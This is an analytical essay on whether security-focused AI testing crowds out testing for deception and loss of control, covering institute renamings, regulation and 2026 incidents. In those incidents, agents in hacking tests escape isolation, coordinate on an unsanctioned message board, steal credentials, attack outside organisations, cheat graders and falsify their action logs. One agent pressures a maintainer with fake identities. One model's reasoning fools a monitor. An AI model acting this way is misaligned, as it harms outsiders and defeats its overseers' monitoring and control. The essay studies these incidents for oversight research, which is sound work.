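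Wang and colleagues' programme is a good one for testing products, and it leaves more room for other testing than the crowding-out argument might suggest. The research they would give lower priority is mainly about social bias and general ethics. They count help with biological weapons among the harms that red teaming addresses, and they ask red teams to look for harms outside the specification and to try to complete a harmful task without the monitor noticing. They also discuss a problem familiar from deception testing, which is that a model under exaggerated threats may realise it is in an experiment and "play along".

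The roadmap's weakness is that it has red teams start from the product's specification and then identify the attackers, their goals and their resources. A model that misleads its own developer may not violate any product specification, and there is no attacker to describe. A red team could look for this as a harm outside the specification, but that work is the most likely to be cut when time runs short. In its own, even narrower summary of the paper, Scale AI says the greater risks are in systems that people can exploit to manipulate users, leak data or commit fraud.

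Wang and colleagues present the opposing view that testing each product against its own policy may miss risks to society as a whole, and that some researchers should therefore adopt a common standard of harm and record how models violate it. They reply that people disagree about what such a standard should contain. This is a strong reply when the harm is an offensive joke, but people disagree much less about pathogens, so the reply is weak there.

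### Britain's renamed institute

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute and dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. This is something like a natural experiment, in which an outside change lets people compare the same organisation before and after it.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early tests: abilities useful to criminals and attackers, effects on society such as bias, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Loss-of-control tests would check, for example, whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself. The paper already included both safety and security in the institute's scope.

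The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, but does not mention loss of control. It announces a new team on criminal misuse and says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change".

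Later documents support the minister on loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In March, UK AISI was hiring for one team to counter misuse and two, Control and Alignment, to counter loss of control.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published that May, covers risks well beyond those posed by attackers. Its Autonomous Systems team uses fault trees and STPA, hazard-analysis methods from safety engineering, to map how people might lose control of AI. The team had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and planned propensity tests for self-preservation and for undermining controls. It also planned tests for three ways a model might hide its behaviour or capabilities: misbehaving too rarely to show up in a small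 sample, waiting to misbehave until a date after testing would have finished, and underperforming when it recognises a test.

The published tests changed in the same direction. In the year before the renaming, the titles and summaries on UK AISI's blog covered hacking, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards, but not tests of whether a model misbehaves unprompted. The first post on such tests appeared in November 2025, nine months after the renaming, and covered three Claude models. Later work covered deliberate underperformance, escape from test environments, sabotage and cheating. Hacking tests also multiplied over the same period.

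This is clearest in the posts that the institute labels "Red Team". The first six, from February to October 2025, are mainly about safeguards, attacks on models and the risks of openly released models. Of the next seven, up to September 2026, one is about jailbreaks and six are about models acting against people's intentions or the monitors meant to catch them. Part of this shift may be due to labelling, since the institute used a separate "Control" label during 2025 and had a "Control Red Team" by July 2026. But the shift does suggest that people with red-team skills can do both jobs.

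This is evidence against the idea that a security mandate by itself crowds out testing for loss of control, but it doesn't show that the renaming helped. Models became far better at acting as agents in those months, which made such tests more practical and more urgent. Without a criminal misuse team, the institute might have done even more of them. The blog posts also cover only what the institute chose to publish, which may not accurately reflect how it spent its time.

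### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute originally had a broad mandate that covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

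The statement does not mention loss of control, and its instruction that the centre look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" concerns adversaries' AI systems. That instruction would clearly cover a Chinese model that secretly worked against its user, but the centre would have to stretch another part of its mandate to cover an American model that did the same thing for its own reasons.

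MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as the same core mission under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risk towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries.

The centre's later history doesn't settle the argument, because so much else went wrong. A new director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. According to ABC News, staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent leader.

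| | Before the 2025 renaming | After it |
|---|---|---|
| UK mandate | Misuse, effects on society including bias, safeguards, loss of control | Weapons, hacking, crime, loss of control; bias dropped |
| UK published tests | Hacking, chemistry, biology, agents, safeguards | The same areas, plus self-copying, sabotage, cheating and unsanctioned attacks |
| US mandate | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as hacking and weapons |
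| US published tests | Joint tests with the UK of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | A joint hacking assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026; publication then stopped |

A security mandate alone does not seem to be enough to push out other testing, because the UK institute had one and kept its work on loss of control. The UK institute also had about eight times the US centre's money. This suggests that budget and stable leadership matter more than the name, though two cases are weak evidence. The US centre is also a poor example of security testing crowding out other testing, because its published security testing stopped as well.

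### What official rules ask developers to test

Different regulators reward different testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must assess their most advanced models for four risks: weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Their evaluations can cover a model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

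California's SB 53 takes a lighter approach, requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. Those risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must also address internally used models that might get around oversight. Developers must report a model that deceives them to undermine their controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, so a company could comply with a superficial one. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

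The federal government has focused its AI testing on hacking. A June 2026 executive order created a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Developers who take part may have to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reports that officials settled the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Those breaches raised the question of whether a model will hack outsiders without being asked, which the assessment doesn't address because it tests only capability.

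| Rule | Status | Weapons and hacking | Loss of control and deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | Signatories must assess both | Signatories must assess loss of control |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers | Must publish how they assess the risk | Must publish how they assess evasion of control, and report some deception |
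| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary | Government tests of hacking | Not covered |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Depends on the audit standards | Depends on the audit standards |

These rules weaken the premise that regulators and customers both favour security testing. Customers mostly want protection from attackers, but the EU and California also ask about the model's own conduct, much as the labs' frameworks do. The federal hacking tests serve national security, but they also test a dangerous capability, which is a kind of testing that security work supposedly crowds out. Only tests for deception and loss of control clearly get less priority under the federal approach, and nobody has shown that a lab dropped one to make room for a hacking test.

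### Audits under the White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors to "monitor model safety". Standards for the controls are due in January.

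The phrase "model safety" is broad enough that an auditor might check that the company limits who can copy a model, that it ran the tests its policy requires, or that the model doesn't mislead people. Security auditors routinely check access, but checking honesty takes thousands of runs and some way of knowing whether the model has recognised the test. If the standards leave the choice open, auditors have an obvious reason to choose the checks they already know how to do.

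Security auditors are already interested in this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest in the rules, since Desai runs a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells AI assurance and the other is a technology auditor. Their worry about undercutting is still sound, because if companies can choose the cheapest audit, auditors are likely to drop the slowest and most uncertain tests first, including those for deception.

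The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors for the government's hacking tests, partly because they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would judge. That would make the assessors more independent, but it would not broaden what they test unless the mandate also changed.

### The charge that present harms lose out

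Some critics argue the opposite, that attention to extreme risks, including loss of control, takes effort away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. Britain's renaming of its AI institute is their best evidence, because the government said outright that the institute would no longer focus on bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the reaction. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the institute's turn towards defence and national security.

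In Britain, the mandate changed more clearly for bias than for loss of control, but it is less clear that any testing was lost. Kyle's letter says that other programmes in the same department deal with bias, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge. The institute's blog doesn't mention any test for bias before the renaming, so no published testing visibly shrank. Other work on society continued, including studies of AI and voters, persuasion, and chatbots that flatter their users.

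In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, objected to sorting risks this way, warning that problems dismissed as "just on the bias side" can quickly get out of control. Sestito also doubted that the rebranding would matter much, saying earlier government efforts had been "largely ineffective anyway".

Scale's researchers and the institute's critics both argue that resources are limited, but they draw opposite conclusions. The researchers want less work on abstract bias so that red teams can study realistic attacks, while the critics want bias to be a priority again. Neither complaint shows that product security is taking money from testing for deception.

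### What security work provides for other tests

Others argue that security work builds skills and access that the other tests need. The evidence for this is better than the evidence for crowding out, though most of it comes from one institute. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The long records of each agent's actions made the cheating visible, even though nobody had designed the evaluations to measure honesty. The unsanctioned attack by Mythos 5 was also discovered during a hacking test, and led to the detailed investigation of the model's reasoning.

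The institute's testing tools can also be used to study both break-ins and lying. It released Inspect, its general testing software, in 2024, and later added tools for isolating agents and reading their records. Under its research agenda, the cyber and autonomy teams work together on whether an AI system could attack its own developer's servers and steal a model. This loss-of-control test would be very hard to build without people who know how to break into networks.

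Government security partners can also provide knowledge that ordinary researchers lack. The 2023 paper argued that only governments could run some tests, because they require very sensitive information. A company or university can't easily find out which missing step would stop someone from building a weapon.

That access involves sensitive work, which is harder to publish. The institute says it can't describe all its methods. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the American framework for testing models was still not public. Researchers elsewhere can't reuse a test they haven't seen, or check whether it leaves out the risk they are worried about.

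## The 2026 agent incidents and how they were classified

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents taking hacking tests had attacked real people or organisations outside the test. Each organisation then had to decide whether the problem was a network vulnerability, a badly built test or a fault in the model. These decisions are the main evidence on whether security thinking misclassifies failures, because the label affected which problems staff fixed.

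### OpenAI's missed warnings

The test at OpenAI was ExploitGym, which gives an agent software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment with some safeguards off, as is usual in capability tests. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, though GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

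OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in May. An agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents in an internal service they all used. Others found the note and began leaving their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents had also got past their isolation and onto the internet.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | How they treated it |
|---|---|---|
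| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | As nothing urgent, though OpenAI now says some early signs should have triggered a response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and someone had gained administrator access to it | As a security incident: they fixed the weakness, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
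| 17 July | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had announced a break-in | As a customer's problem: OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | As unexpected model behaviour: they investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The agents' files contained stolen Hugging Face credentials | As the likely cause of the Hugging Face break-in |

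The alert on 27 June was the best chance to prevent the attack. The responders found the source and recognised the message board, but the test went on, probably because hacking is expected in a hacking test and the alert looked like a false alarm. Staff would presumably have shut out a stranger who did the same things. A stricter security approach that treated the agent as a possible insider threat might therefore have stopped the test two weeks before the attack.

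The July repair fixed the server competently, but it could not undo what the research model had learned in training. Staff removed a shared credential, blocked the weak points, rebuilt the service and told its developer about the flaw. The rebuild incidentally erased the message board. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board. The model had been in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded this kind of communication.

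Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took limited private data and four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the attack involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

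OpenAI says that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. Yet on-call responders had identified the board a week earlier, and another team had seen it in May. This strongly supports the claim that the incident was misclassified. Staff labelled the event as a compromised service, repaired it accordingly, and restarted the same agents without examining why they had broken in.

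The same facts also fit a simpler explanation: people who knew something important failed to pass it on. OpenAI doesn't identify the team that saw the board in May. If it was a research team with no security duties, the failure wasn't unique to security staff.

### Security lessons and alignment lessons

After OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, outsiders asked for different things. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defences, and details of the attack for others to study. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a question that better defences would not answer: "How did it rationalize its behavior?"

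OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, has separate chapters on security and alignment. The security chapter advises companies to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. It recommends several independent controls, so that one failure doesn't expose everything, and continuous testing by a company's own red-team agents. These measures would help contain a misbehaving agent. But the chapter also discusses at length criminals who might copy the method, although no criminal took part in this incident.

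The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) deals with why the agents acted as they did. It identifies four patterns: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that agents had increasingly probed systems they had no reason to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing the original, broke into the system where the original was stored, copied it and got a good score.

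Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly rarely gave up, and they were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

OpenAI's remedies draw on both chapters. It has greatly expanded chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes while it works. The company already used monitoring for many training runs and most internal coding work, but not for these tests. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

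OpenAI is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which a firewall cannot do. It is specifying in its incident plan which behaviours staff must escalate and who can halt a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June the default was to continue. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour may not "always fit neatly" into its existing safety and security categories, so it seems sensible to have a rule that doesn't require staff to choose a category first.

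### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

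OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority ever used the board. But of 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they got it. Many attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how that grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the text.

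Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One said so and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

This is much better evidence about propensity than a test that asks a model what it would do, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It is also evidence of deception, because agents developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All of these entries were small, obvious trials meant to fool the automated grader. Attempts to mislead people were rarer, but one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

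The investigation had serious limits:

- OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records that the investigators saw came from 7 July or later.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded.
- The investigators could not run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away.
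- They had six days on site and far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly because they worried about discouraging companies from inviting future investigators. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that the team was too small and its scope too narrow, and one denied that the report was independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when the data proved incomplete.

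The third question they could not examine matters most for the misclassification claim. The public has only OpenAI's own account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June and why the July review missed the message board, because nobody outside the company has published a check of either.

### The UK institute's incident

AISI's case also began with a security alert. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a hacking test. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the records showed that the institute had run one challenge 122 times with seven models, and that in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

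In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several online identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

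This was not an escape, because AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and no agent tried to break into AISI's other systems. A security team watching only for escapes would have had nothing to report. The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic, because AISI had no system for watching the agents' conduct as they worked. An agent that sent the same manipulative messages through an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

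The test also had faults. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI hadn't thought safety-trained models needed to be told. But AISI says these faults don't fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs the agent overstepped despite having everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

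Mythos 5 also overstepped more often than Sol, in 9 of 43 runs (21%) compared with 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are rough, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

AISI first classified the event as a security incident, but that label did not prevent it from then studying the event as an alignment problem too. It tightened its rules on internet access, began building live monitoring and added checks that tasks are solvable. It also audited Mythos 5 for alignment and published the audit in November.

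### Anthropic's changing explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

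Each of the three models involved responded differently to signs that its target was real:

| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
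| An unreleased research model | Searched about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic found these cases by reading old records, after security monitoring had failed to raise the alarm in any of them. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The public registry's own security system did remove the malicious package after about an hour.

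Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. On this reading, the models did what the test asked and had a false but arguably reasonable belief about where they were. The resulting fixes were mostly better isolation, clearer instructions and closer supervision of partners.

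A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

In a later, longer assessment, Anthropic went further and said it should not have used what its models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. Its researchers had returned to points in the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it usually continued the attack when the researchers reran that decision.

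Anthropic has asked METR to investigate. While gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its original search had missed. METR will have eight weeks, possibly more, and can look at records from outside the dates of the incidents. These terms are much better than those the investigators had at OpenAI.

The change of label led Anthropic to add tests for biased reasoning and recklessness, including a hacking task with faulty settings and no permitted solution. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic would have had less reason to measure this if it had kept its first explanation. In fairness, the company published that explanation within a week of finding the incidents, called the distinction imprecise and was already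 talking to METR.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a small sample of ordinary runs would almost certainly have missed it. That rate is a poor measure of the models' tendencies, however, because in most of those runs the model never had the same opportunity.

Anthropic's security work had also left a gap. From April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security. "What this work missed was evaluations," the company wrote, especially those run by outside partners. The test environments had seemed low-risk because everything in them was fictional. In this rare public record of a company moving staff to security, Anthropic says the staff came from products and model training. It doesn't mention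 moving anyone who tests for deception, so the record doesn't show security work crowding out that testing.

### Faulty tests or a tendency in the models

One explanation for the summer's incidents is that the tests were at fault. All of them involved instructions to hack something, with safeguards off, and many included tasks that the agents couldn't complete within the rules. A LessWrong reader argued that ExploitGym was a significant cause of the Hugging Face attack and that companies should retire it. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

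The effect of instructions supports this reading. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the software and instructions that customers get. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack.

The other reading is that the models have a persistent tendency to pursue a task by harmful means. Faulty tests alone can't explain why Mythos 5 overstepped much more often than Sol on the same challenge, or why it did worse than its successors in Anthropic's replica. They also don't explain the runs in which AISI's agents had a legitimate solution available.

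Anthropic has experimental evidence on where such a tendency might come from. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises, mostly ones in which earlier models had found a way to cheat. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, much as OpenAI's agents had. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, though Anthropic doubts that such rewards are the only cause.

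The two readings are therefore partly compatible. A broken exercise in training can teach a model to cheat, and a broken task in a test can then prompt it to cheat. Fixing the tests would prevent some incidents but wouldn't change what the model had learned in training.

Tasks in ordinary work can also be broken, for example by a missing file or a server that is down. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents tried to get round its isolation while filling in a spreadsheet, because the task depended on documents it couldn't reach. The agent failed, and it was in training at the time, not working for a customer. But the attempt weakens the argument that only hacking tests bring out this behaviour, and a company that attributes all the summer's incidents to test design would have no reason to follow it up.

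The security approach handles some of this well, without anyone having to determine what the models believed. Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents whatever the models were inclined to do. The company also found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

But some defences depend on the model's own account. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had written so insistently that its surroundings were simulated that the monitor, itself an AI system, accepted the claim. A company has to study biased reasoning as a behaviour to know about this weakness.

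### Whether the agents went "rogue"

"Rogue" can mean several things when applied to these incidents. The Hugging Face attack fits OWASP's broad entry on rogue agents well. So does AISI's most serious case, because the agent invented identities and disguised what it had done.

The everyday sense of a rogue agent, one that has abandoned its job to pursue its own aims, fits less well. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise they had been given, and in some cases the models tried to stop. It also found no attempts to hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents are harder to classify because they started out trying to pass a test, but some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials and access for the group. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. They had drifted far from their instructions but were still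 trying to beat the same test.

The word also affects who is blamed. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called OpenAI's disclosure "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Saying that an AI acted on its own can make the product sound impressive and its maker seem uninvolved, but OpenAI had trained the model, switched off the safeguards and restarted the tests. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* made the opposite complaint, that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Both complaints can be right, because a company can be responsible for what its agent did even if nobody told the agent to do it.

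"Loss of control" has a more precise meaning, but it still leaves room for argument. The agents clearly acted outside their authority, but it is less clear whether people could readily stop them. AISI ended its runs within an hour of discovering the problem, which counts against using the term there. OpenAI began stopping its tests soon after the alert on 19 July, but by then the agents had been loose for 11 days. It did not shut down the research model's family until 23 July, and staff found one more version still running on 29 July. None of this meets the strict definition, under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which seems fair, because its staff couldn't stop the agents for most of those 11 days without knowing they were loose.
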